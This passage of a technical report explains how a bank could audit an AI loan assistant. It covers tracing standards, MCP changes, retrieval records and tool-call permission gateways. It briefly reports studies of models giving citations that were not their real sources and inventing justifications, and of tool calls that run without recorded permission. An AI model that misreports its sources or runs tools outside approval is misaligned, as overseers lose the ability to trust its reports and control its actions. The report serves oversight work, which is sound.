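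| Gateway between model and tools | Tool name, inputs, result, blocked calls | Retrieval and calculations inside the application; often, who or what started the task |
| Receiving system | The letter sent, the record changed, the reviewer's click | Why the assistant recommended it; failed or blocked attempts |

The application is the natural place to record retrieval because only it has the full text that went to the model, but developers have to add the recording code. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises them to add it by hand for any tool that automatic recording does not cover. A debt calculator that the bank wrote itself could easily be such a tool, and unless developers add the code, its calls will be missing from a trace that looks complete.

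A gateway can record every tool call in one format, whichever team built the assistant, as long as no call can bypass it. Nian and colleagues tested a gateway called Aegis, which intercepts each call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It records the tool's name, full inputs, output, time and the policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. This is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The developers ran these tests on their own tool, so the results show that the method is feasible but not how it would perform in a bank. Aegis records which component made a call but only part of the chain behind it, which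 can include another agent that delegated the task.

Only the receiving system can show what took effect. A gateway may record that the assistant requested a letter, while the letter system can show whether it was sent and with what wording. But receiving systems often discard the information that links their entries to the run. Nian and colleagues give the example of a ticketing system that keeps an agent's output and strips out the details of how the agent produced it.

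For the loan assistant, the bank would need to record retrieval in the application, tool calls at a gateway and the reviewer's response in the case-management software. Some overlap between these records is useful. If the application's log shows that the calculator received €2,600 but the gateway's log shows €2,400, the auditor knows where to look for the fault.

Reconstructing missing records afterwards is a poor substitute for keeping them at the time. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in a model's wording so that an auditor can later work out which of several agents wrote each part of a text. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly in the main tests. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, although the alternatives reached at most about 4%. The method must also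 be running when the text is generated, and it cannot recover a calculator input that nobody stored.

### Linking the steps of one run

Records from separate places are useful only if an auditor can join them. Within a trace, each span carries the identifier of the whole trace, its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that started it. From these, software can rebuild the run as a tree:

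```
Loan assistant run
├── Policy search
├── Model reply: request for the calculator
├── Calculator call, recorded by the assistant
│   └── Calculator call, recorded by the calculator's server
└── Model reply: recommendation
```

The indented line comes from a different program, possibly one that another company runs. It belongs to the tree only if the assistant passed its identifiers along with the call. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines how to pass them. Its main field, `traceparent`, contains the trace's identifier, the calling span's identifier and a flag for whether the caller is recording the trace. The calculator's server puts the trace identifier on its own span and names the calling span as the parent. If the assistant does not pass the field on, the two programs produce separate traces. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the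 database vendor Greptime, describes this as a common fault.

The tree shows which step started which, but not which information a step relied on. An auditor can see that the policy search came before the recommendation, but has to infer that the recommendation relied on version 14.

The trace usually stops at the human review, because trace context travels inside a request from one program to the next, and a recommendation waiting in a queue is not a request. If the reviewer opens the case three hours later, the case-management software starts a new trace with a new identifier. The bank then has one trace that ends with the recommendation and another that begins when the reviewer opens the case, and nothing in either connects them.

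The simplest remedy is to put the bank's case number on every record in both systems. But if the applicant sends in a new payslip and the assistant runs again, both runs will have the same case number, and the auditor cannot use it to tell which recommendation the reviewer confirmed. The review record should therefore also contain the trace identifier of the recommendation that was on the screen. OpenTelemetry's span links can connect spans in different traces, but the queue has to store the first trace's identifiers until the reviewer opens the case.

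Another field, `baggage`, passes values chosen by the developer between programs, and could carry the case number through the automated part of the run. OpenTelemetry does not copy these values onto spans automatically, so each program has to be set up to do so. The values may also reach outside suppliers, so a meaningless number is safer than the applicant's name. Before relying on any of this, the bank should follow a few test cases from application to letter and check that the identifiers are still present after each transfer.

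### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Records from different suppliers are easier to join if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes such names as "semantic conventions", including a set for generative AI that covers model requests, retrieval, tool calls and agents. With its default settings, a tool that follows these conventions gives a bank much less than an audit record, because it doesn't record most of the content.

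| Step | Standard fields | Only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search | That a search ran; the data source | Search text; documents returned |
| Calculator call | Tool name; call identifier | Inputs; result |
| Model request | Model requested; model that answered; amount of text | Instructions, messages and output |
| Human review | None defined | None defined |

For the loan refusal, a standard installation would record that a search and a calculation ran without failing, but not version 14 or the €2,400. Even with document recording switched on, the convention specifies only each document's identifier and relevance score, so the version appears only if the bank includes it in the identifier or adds a field. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists operations for creating and running an agent but none for a review by a person, so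 the bank has to define that record itself.

Leaving out content by default is sensible for engineers. Prompts and outputs are long and often contain personal data, and the people who monitor response times don't need to read loan applications. OpenTelemetry gives developers three options: record no content, record it on the spans, or store it separately and put a reference on the span. It recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, because the organisation can then set different access rules for the content.

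Separate storage also makes it possible to keep content for traces that are not sampled. Under the conventions, a recording tool that supports a function for uploading content should call it whether or not the trace is in the sample. A bank could therefore keep 1% of its traces for engineers and the content of every loan case for auditors. But the reference to the content is on the span. If sampling discards the span, nobody can find the content through the trace, so the bank also needs to index the content store by case number.

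OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", the stage before it promises stability, and had published no date for a stable version as of May 2026, according to Greptime. Every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, and retrieval spans were added only in 1.40. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notes that the conventions now have their own repository. According to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, they are still labelled Development there.

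Greptime considers it reasonable to build on the conventions now, since the core concepts have settled even if field names may change. That is probably right for an engineer's dashboard, but an audit record has to remain readable for years. The bank should therefore store the version of the conventions with each trace and keep a list of what each field meant. This matters more with older recording tools, because OpenTelemetry tells those built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep their old field names unless the user switches. Two assistants in the same bank could therefore record the same fact under different names.

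### The 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. If the bank's calculator runs on an MCP server, the protocol determines much of what a gateway can record about each call. A revision released on 28 July 2026 changed this in several ways.

The Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions. Previously, the application and server exchanged messages to open a connection, and over the web the server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to include. Each request is now self-contained, so any copy of a server can handle it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An auditor can now normally identify the application and protocol version from one logged request, without finding the opening exchange. But a bank that grouped its tool calls by session identifier now needs to use the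 trace identifier or case number instead. If a server needs to keep information between calls, it can issue an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary input. This identifier appears in the record only if the bank records inputs.

One intended call may now leave two requests in the log, so an auditor who counts requests could conclude that the assistant ran the tool twice. If a tool needs a confirmation partway through, the server returns a request for it, and the application resends the original call with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol changelog adds that the application must also resend the call, under a new request identifier, if the connection breaks before the result arrives.

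Calls sent over the web must also carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. A log of headers alone would show that the assistant called the calculator but would omit the €2,400, which is in the message body.

The revision also deprecates MCP's own logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the application that called it. The feature still works, but under the new version a server may send these messages only for requests that ask for them. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* (2026) states that the feature will not be removed before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and that nothing within the protocol replaces it. The project directs developers to OpenTelemetry or ordinary program output instead. A bank that relied on a supplier's server for these messages now has to arrange another way of getting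 them, preferably in the contract.

Traces are now easier to link because the revision documents where to put `traceparent`, `tracestate` (which holds vendors' own tracing data) and `baggage` in an MCP request. Some software already did this, but according to a Model Context Protocol proposal, traces would break if other software added a prefix to the names. The release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) says that with fixed names, a trace can follow a tool call from the application through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree. The proposal describes how to pass the fields on but does not require it, so the bank still has to test each supplier's server.

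### Linking a run to versions and approvals

A trace can show that the assistant ran under a particular configuration without showing what the configuration contained or who approved it. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose keeps this information as a separate series of events. Each event has a time, an actor, a type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment concerned. Some events come from software, such as a completed deployment or a change to the prompt template, retrieval settings or model settings. People enter others:

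- an approval, for example of a new model version;
- a waiver, which permits a departure from a standard control within stated limits;
- an attestation, such as a statement that testing is complete.

The record of each of these human decisions gives the person or role responsible, the reason, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents. Organisations can add rules for their sector, such as requiring an approval event before any deployment. A program can check that rule in the same way as the rule about refusals.

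To connect this trail to a single refusal, the bank has to record the deployment identifier on the run. An auditor can then find the last configuration change before the run. During a gradual rollout, some applicants get the old configuration and others the new one, so the time of the run isn't enough to tell which one applied. Recording the configuration's version on the run itself is safer. Greptime notes that an application can request a model by a general name and receive an answer from a specific dated version. OpenTelemetry has a field for each name, and the bank should record both.

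For the loan refusal, these events could help explain why the assistant used version 14. If the credit committee approved version 15 but nobody added it to the policy store, the fault lies in how the bank releases policies, and it has probably affected every applicant since version 15 came into force. If version 15 was in the store, the search returned the wrong document, and the auditor has to examine the retrieval record to find out why.

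Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical health care example. An AI assistant drafts visit notes for doctors, and a patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the office needs to know which version and prompt template were active at each visit, how these changed, and how often doctors accepted the draft almost unedited. The first two come from the trail of versions and approvals, but the last requires a record of each doctor's response.

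The researchers built a small open-source library to show that such a trail is practical. It records training runs automatically and lets compliance staff enter approvals from a command line, without changing the application's code. For live requests it stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and optionally a short preview. An auditor can use the hash to check that a saved copy of a prompt is genuine, but cannot recover the prompt from it, so the bank still has to store the text itself.

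If a supplier hosts the assistant, the supplier owns much of the version history and may refuse to share its logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier provide a signed reference to the relevant event, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The bank can store that reference with its own deployment record. An auditor could then confirm which model version the supplier had recorded without seeing the rest of the supplier's log.

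## Recording what the system retrieved

An auditor can learn from a run's identifiers and version history which assistant handled the loan application and how the bank had configured it. To find out which lending limit the assistant read, the auditor also needs a record of the search. A search has several stages, and any of them could have excluded version 15 of the policy.

### One search, stage by stage

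A search starts with a question, which may come from an employee or from the assistant's standing instructions. The assistant often rewrites the question before searching, so "Does this application meet our lending policy?" might become "maximum debt-to-income ratio personal loan". The record should contain both the original question and the rewrite, because a poor rewrite can make even a good search engine return the wrong document. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewriting medical queries and filtering out irrelevant passages gave all nine language models tested higher average accuracy than ordinary retrieval.

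The search service then narrows the collection. The assistant may request only documents about personal loans, and the service may add its own filters, such as one that hides documents the account running the search has no right to read. The record needs to include every filter the service applied and the account whose rights it used. Otherwise, a reviewer may be unable to explain why two identical queries returned different passages. The record can also show that a filter was missing. In this case, a filter that admitted only policies in force would have excluded version 14.

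Many of these services search by meaning. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, an index stores the lists, and the service finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. The bank should record the versions of both the embedding model and the index. A new embedding model can change the ranking even if every document stays the same, and the search cannot find a policy added to the store after the last index update.

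The service returns a list of candidates with relevance scores, and a second model, called a reranker, may reorder them. For each candidate, including those not sent to the model, the record needs the document, its version, the passage's position in it, the score, and the rank before and after reordering. If version 15, the right policy, ranked sixth and the application sent only five passages to the model, the candidate list would show why the model did not receive it. Scores are comparable only within one search setup, and a score of 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance that the passage is the right one.

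Finally, the application places the selected passages in the prompt. The record needs their exact text and order, and a note of anything the application cut to fit a length limit. A passage can lose its meaning when software separates it from its surroundings. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) recommends that each passage keep its heading, source identifier and relevant table context, and notes that a question about falling profits may need a results table, management's explanation and the footnote that defines the comparison. The loan assistant could not detect that the policy was out of date if it received only a sentence containing "40%", without the heading "Version 14".

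The recording tool may also shorten text, because OpenTelemetry allows tools to filter or truncate the messages they record. A passage that ends mid-sentence in the log may therefore have reached the model whole. The bank should mark cuts to the prompt separately from cuts to the log.

Searches that fail or find nothing also belong in the record, along with what the assistant did next. If the policy search times out, the assistant might try again, stop, or answer from whatever it learned about lending in training. A search can also return a full list with nothing useful in it, which a log of result counts alone would not reveal. Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts judge the results for 200 queries. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the queries none of them was.

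### OpenTelemetry's retrieval span

OpenTelemetry defines a span for retrieval, with these fields:

| Field | When to record it | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Always | `retrieval` |
| `error.type` | If the search failed | Absent |
| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | When applicable | `lending-policies` |
| `gen_ai.provider.name`, `gen_ai.request.model` | When applicable or available | Search supplier and model |
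| `gen_ai.request.top_k` | Recommended | 20 |
| `server.address`, `server.port` | Address recommended; port if the address is set | Location of the search service |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Only if the developer opts in | `maximum debt-to-income ratio personal loan` |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Only if the developer opts in | `{"id": "lending-policy", "score": 0.91}` and others |

When the two optional fields are off, an empty search looks the same as one that returned 20 passages, because neither is recorded as an error and the span has no standard field for the number of results. OpenTelemetry's description of `top_k` is also ambiguous, because it calls the field a sampling setting, which normally controls how a model picks its next word. A bank that uses `top_k` for the number of passages to retrieve should document that.

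If both versions of the policy share the identifier `lending-policy`, the table entry could describe either one, even with both fields on. The score would not distinguish them, since they differ mainly in one number and would probably score almost the same. An identifier such as `lending-policy-v14` would show which version was retrieved, but an auditor would still need the text to see its limit.

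The retrieval span also has no standard fields for filters, access rights, the index version, reranking or text cut for length, so the bank has to define its own. A separate embeddings span has fields for the embedding model's name and the length of its vectors.

### A fuller record of the loan search

With those fields added, the record of the policy search might look like this. The details are invented, like the rest of the case.

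| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Run | Trace identifier and case number |
| Time of search | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Question | Does this application meet our lending policy? |
| Rewritten query | maximum debt-to-income ratio personal loan |
| Account and filters | Loan assistant's account; personal loans only; no filter for policies in force |
| Index | Built 28 August 2026; embedding model version 3 |
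| Candidates | 20, each with document, version, position, score and both ranks |
| Top candidate | Lending policy, version 14, section 4.2; score 0.91; first before and after reordering |
| Validity of version 14 | Ended 31 August 2026 |
| Passages given to the model | First five candidates, full text, in order |
| Text of the first passage | "Monthly debt payments must not exceed 40% of monthly income." |
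| Cut for length | 15 candidates left out; no passage shortened |
| Result | Completed; fresh search, not from a cache |

The validity date shows that the assistant read an outdated policy. The index date explains this, because the bank built the index before version 15 came into force on 1 September. None of the 20 candidates came from that version. The auditor would next check whether version 15 was missing from the index altogether, because improving the ranking would not fix that.

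### Three ways to preserve the text

The bank can store the full text of each passage, store a reference to it, or preserve the whole index.

| Method | What an auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read exactly what the model received | Duplicates any personal data in the passages |
| Identifier, version and hash | Fetch the document and confirm that nobody has changed it | Useless if the document store deletes old versions |
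| Snapshot of the index | Search again and see what else was available | Large, and needs the same search software and embedding model |

Full text takes less space than one might expect. For a bank that makes 10,000 decisions a day with 20 passages of 2 kB each:

10,000 × 20 × 2 kB = 400,000 kB, or 400 MB a day

400 MB × 365 = 146,000 MB, or about 146 GB a year

A year of retrieved passages would fit on an ordinary laptop, and most of the text would be repeated, because thousands of applicants are judged against the same few pages of policy. The system can instead store each passage once and refer to it by hash in each decision record. If the policy store holds 5,000 passages, one copy of each takes up 10 MB. At 32 bytes per hash, the references add 6.4 MB a day, or about 2.3 GB a year.

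A reference to a retrieved passage needs the document version and the passage's start and end positions in the document. A passage number isn't precise enough, because software splits documents into passages and a change to the splitting rules can turn "version 14, passage 7" into different text.

An index snapshot is the only one of the three that lets an auditor repeat the search and see what it missed. Snapshots are also wasteful, since saving a 50 GB index every day would take about 18 TB a year. A dated list of every document added to or removed from the index would show most of the same things and take up much less space.

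For the loan assistant, it is probably best to store one copy of each distinct passage, include the hashes of the retrieved passages in each run's record, and keep a dated list of index changes. Passages from the applicant's file need separate treatment because they contain personal data and rarely repeat.

### Web pages and caches

References work poorly for live web pages, because the bank does not control old versions. If an assistant looks up an employer's website to check that the company exists, the page may have changed or vanished by the time the applicant complains. The bank should store the text that reached the model, with the time of the visit and the final address after any redirects. A screenshot or a later copy may not match that text, because sites show different content to different visitors, and the assistant may have received only an extract. When a model provider runs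 the web search on its own servers, the bank should check whether the response includes the page text or only links.

To save time, a search service may answer a repeated query with cached results. The run's timestamp would then be current even if the passages had been retrieved days earlier, and an auditor could find version 14 of a document in the results when the index held version 15 at that time. The record should therefore state whether the results came from a cache and when the original search took place. OpenTelemetry's existing cache fields record how much of a prompt the model provider had already processed, so they do not show how old a document is.

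### Retrieved does not mean used

A perfect retrieval record shows which passages the model received, but not whether it used them. The model may have ignored a passage or answered from what it learned in training. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each retrieved document influenced the answers of three small open models. The models often ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on one that the search had ranked lower. In some setups, such mismatches affected more than 70% of queries.

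An auditor can test whether a passage influenced a decision by running the recorded prompt several times unchanged, to see how much the answer varies, and then running it as many times with that passage deleted. If the assistant refuses the loan in all ten runs with the passage and in two of ten without it, the passage almost certainly influenced the decision. The auditor needs the full prompt and the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

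Deleting a passage to see whether the answer changes can also mislead if the same fact appears in several places. Suppose the search returned the policy and a staff guide, and both state the 40% limit. Deleting the policy passage would not change the answer, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the assistant had ignored the limit.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in long documents that contain text, tables and charts. In one set of test questions, 19.5% required a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. The share was higher for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions. The researchers then tested four models with the marked location hidden, and again with every known copy hidden too. Between 41% and 56% of the answers that were originally correct stayed correct in the first test but not in the second.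 Those percentages are based on only 25 to 32 questions per model. An AI did the original labelling, although two people who rechecked 60 questions agreed with most of it.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the answer needs one particular passage, whether it depends on the fact stated there, and which passage the model read. Removing one passage tests only the first, and removing every passage that states the fact tests the second. Neither test can show which passage the model read. To test whether the loan decision depended on the 40% limit, an auditor should remove every passage that states it. Replacing version 14 of the policy with version 15 separately tests whether the outdated policy changed the outcome.

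### Dividing the credit among passages

Source-attribution methods extend removal tests by scoring each passage's influence. Several use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a shared result among its contributors. A passage's Shapley value is the average change it makes when added to the prompt, taken over every order in which the passages could be added.

If the assistant refuses the loan whenever it has seen either the policy or the staff guide, removing one at a time gives both a score of zero. Under the Shapley method, whichever passage is added first changes the outcome and scores 1, while the other scores 0, so each averages one half. Yuan and colleagues found that an attribution method they tested split credit in the same way. An auditor should therefore add up the scores of passages that state the same fact, or an important rule may look unimportant because several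 passages state it.

The exact calculation tests every combination of passages, which for 20 passages means 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 combinations. Randl and colleagues cap the number of combinations at ten per passage, which would mean 200 runs for the loan. That is practical for one disputed refusal but not for every decision. Their method also keeps the original answer fixed and measures how the model's probability for each word changes, and some hosted models do not give customers those probabilities.

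*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation and no repeated runs. It uses only the query, the sources and the answer to score how well each source supports the answer's key points. But a source can support an answer that the model produced without using it, so these scores are weaker evidence of which sources the model used.

### How often citations support the claim

Many systems cite passages for each statement, but these citations don't reliably show what the model used. The cited passage may not support the statement, or it may support it even though the model got the statement from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped to cause the statement.

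Some of the largest tests of citation correctness come from medicine. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support in their sources. Kim, Sohn and colleagues found that only 41.3% of the retrieved passages cited by GPT-4o were relevant, and 43.0% of those cited by Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

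In the same study, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. A bank with a good retrieval record can catch these errors automatically by checking that every passage the assistant cites was in its prompt.

Checking that a source exists is much easier than checking that it supports the claim. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, analysed all 4,979 citations that a clinical search tool gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's medical claims. In law, *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses "misgrounded" for a citation to a real source that does not support the point. These citations take longer to catch than invented ones because a lawyer has to read the case instead of just searching for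 it.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right sources. On questions about Canadian case law, *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) reports accuracy of 58% to 63% even when the models received the right documents. An AI judge scored the answers, and two other AI judges agreed with it only moderately to strongly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of legal AI, notes that published tests cover particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. A bank therefore cannot assume that an error rate from any of these studies applies to its own assistant, and has to check a sample of that assistant's citations.

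### Citations added after the fact

Faithfulness is harder to test, because a faithful citation and an unfaithful one can look identical. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) took four consecutive words from a model's answer and added them to a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, leaving the real source in the prompt. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

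Citations moved to the altered passage 14.0% and 14.8% of the time on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third Wikipedia set, and 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. Training the model to give correct answers did not detectably improve its citations.

These results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three others trained from it. Some of these results also have an innocent explanation. The models were told to answer from the passages, so citing the altered passage was arguably reasonable once it contained the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied.

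Wallat and colleagues' earlier figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations calls for more caution because they did not measure how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan's baseline model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, a less alarming rate given that it had cited the same passage in every case before the change.

### Can AI check the citations?

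Checking every citation by hand would be slow, so several groups have tested whether AI can do it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them. Across 14 model configurations, the models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Telling the models to check the cited page raised those rates but produced more false alarms.

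The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, GPT-5 approved a quotation about reading statements in context, although the cited page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City, and its justification included an invented paraphrase. When GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page and the text contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have shown. A bank could therefore require its assistant to quote the exact sentence it relies on, and use simple software to check that the sentence appears in the stored passage.

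False alarms are also a problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were right.

*GANDR* (2026) reports better results from splitting an answer into single claims and labelling each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Two law-trained annotators agreed on the labels for 131 of 148 claims. On those 131 claims, the tool found 87.5% of the ones that needed attention, and 80.2% of its warnings were correct. The sample contained equal numbers of each label. If the tool labelled most claims "supported" in ordinary use, it would probably miss a larger share of the claims that need attention.

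The loan assistant applied a 40% limit and cited version 14 of the policy, which does set that limit, so even a perfect citation checker would have approved the citation. The error is in the policy's dates, which need a separate check.

### LEDGER's graphs of claims and evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu built LEDGER, a prototype that arranges an agent's records as a graph, to help auditors find the ones that matter. An auditor can follow the graph back from a claim to its evidence. LEDGER runs alongside the agent and copies the session's messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into steps and phases, and links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

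For the loan, an auditor could start at "refuse, debt ratio too high" and follow one link to the calculator's 45% result, then another to the €2,400 input. A separate link from the refusal would lead to the 40% limit and version 14. Each point in the graph opens the original record, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the model's summary.

The developers demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software component was missing, and the graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the final report. In the other, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a programming library. After the code passed its tests, the agent noticed that the function mishandled missing points, and added a fix and a test for it. Unlike the finished code, the graph shows which test covered which part of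 the function.

Both examples are technical tasks with files and tests to inspect, and neither involves a decision about a person. The developers did not measure how often the links were correct or whether auditors found more errors with the graph. They acknowledge that the model's grouping and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and propose building several graphs of the same session to check whether they match. A "supports" link is only the model's interpretation of the records. If the graph connected version 14 to the refusal, an auditor would know where to look but would still need a removal test to find out whether the passage had influenced the answer.

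## Recording what the system did with its tools

The other mistake in the loan refusal was that the assistant passed the wrong income to the calculator. A record of the policy search cannot show this, so an auditor needs a record of the tool call itself. One log line is rarely enough, because a tool call involves several events that may not match.

### Four events in one tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, follows the usual loop of request, execution and result. Many organisations add a permission check before the call runs. That makes four events to record:

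1. the proposed call, with the tool and values the model asked for;
2. the permission check, in which other software allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve;
3. the executed call, with the tool and values that actually ran;
4. the returned result, meaning the text the model received.

An application might change the content along the way by filling in a missing value, converting a currency or shortening a long result. A log that reduces all four events to "calculator called, 45%" does not show any such change.

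| Missing event | What the auditor can't establish |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | Whether a wrong value came from the model or from the software around it; what the model asked for when no call ran |
| Permission check | Whether anything authorised the call, and under which rule |
| Executed call | Whether the tool ran at all, and with which values |
| Returned result | What the model knew when it wrote its recommendation |

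If the bank recorded only the executed call, with an income of €2,400, the record would not show whether the model entered the wrong figure or proposed €2,600 and the application replaced it with an older figure from the customer database. If the application was at fault, every applicant with an outdated customer record could be affected, and a better model would not help.

### An approved call may never run

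A permission log can differ from what the system did. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested how far the two can diverge. The software in the test decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. It saves each decision to a database before answering and gives no permission if the save fails.

Shaw sent the software 155,946 requests over 70 runs, 65 of which included a deliberate fault such as a crashed database or a frozen network. Every decision that reached the requesting program was in the record exactly once. But the record also held decisions on 287 requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 requests got answers after more than two seconds, by which time the product's own client software would have timed out.

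Depending on a setting, the client software then either abandons the call or runs it without permission and records that it did so. In a separate test, it ran 65 calls without permission, and the slow permission service later recorded a decision for each of them. An auditor who added the permitted calls to the calls run without permission would have counted those 65 twice.

Shaw therefore advises auditors to read the permission record as a list of decisions, and to combine it with the application's own log if they need to know what ran. Shaw ran the tests on one laptop and built both the software and the program that checked it, so the counts are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a bank. The gap would exist anywhere, because a connection can always fail between saving a decision and delivering it.

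### The model may not see what the tool found

A tool can work correctly and still mislead the model, because separate code usually turns its result into text. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this in a research assistant for a historical archive. A user asked for documents from 1920, and the database contained 4,772 matches. The search tool fetched at most 20, and the text it gave the model began "Found 20 document(s)". A lending assistant could make the same mistake if a tool returned 20 of an applicant's 300 bank transactions without indicating that there were more.

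Jeffries gave three models the same tool results in two wordings, one that left out such limits and one that stated them, in 1,200 runs overall. Stating the limits reduced the rate of unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points for three of the four kinds of omission tested. It barely helped with the fourth, in which models used a document's number as if it were the number of a scanned page.

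AI checkers that saw only the tool's text failed to catch false answers when that text was incomplete. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers involving the three kinds of omission that clearer wording had helped with, and had three models judge each one. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments when the tool's wording was incomplete and rejected them in all 90 when it was complete. The complete wording also told models how to handle the information, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions.

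A bank should therefore record both the tool's original result and the exact text that reached the model. If it kept only the text, an auditor would be in the same position as those checkers. MCP tools can return structured data alongside text. When they do, the record should also show which of the two the application passed to the model.

### The calculator call in full

A complete record of the calculator call might look like this. As before, the details are invented.

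| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Run and call | Trace identifier, case number and call identifier |
| Tool | `debt_ratio` on the bank's calculator server, release 2.3 |
| Description given to the model | "Divides monthly debt payments by monthly income"; hash of the full definition |
| Proposed arguments | Monthly debt payments €1,080; monthly income €2,400 |
| Permission check | Allowed at 10:42:11 UTC, under the rule "loan assistant may use calculators" |
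| Executed arguments | Same as proposed |
| Start and end | 10:42:11.020 to 10:42:11.034 UTC |
| Result | 0.45 |
| Text returned to the model | "Debt ratio: 45%" |
| Errors, retries, blocked attempts | None |
| Identity and authority | Loan assistant's own account; permission to assess personal loans |
| Lasting effect | None |

The mistake in this table is visible only in the arguments, which don't use the verified income of €2,600. That income would have given a ratio of 41.5%.

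The arguments don't show where the model got €2,400. The bank could require the assistant to name a source for each value, such as a line on a payslip. A safer design would give the calculator only the case number and let it fetch the verified income itself. The model then couldn't give the calculator a wrong income figure, but the record would have to include the income the calculator fetched, or nobody could check the calculation.

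**Version and description.** The model chooses its values by reading the tool's description, so a small edit can change a decision. If someone had changed "monthly income" to "monthly income after deductions", €2,400 might have matched the new description but still been the wrong figure for the decision. An MCP tool definition includes a name, a description and the expected inputs, but the specification lists no version field. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, describes a gateway that stores a hash of each tool's definition when the organisation approves the tool. If a later hash differs, the definition has changed. The hash doesn't cover the program behind the definition, so the bank also needs a release number from whoever runs the tool.

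MCP tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The record of a tool call should therefore identify the server as well as the tool. The server's address is preferable to its name, because the specification doesn't guarantee that server names are unique either.

MCP reports tool-call errors in two ways. If the request is faulty, for example because it names an unknown tool, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, the server returns an ordinary result marked `isError: true`. A log that counts only protocol errors would record the second kind of failure as a success.

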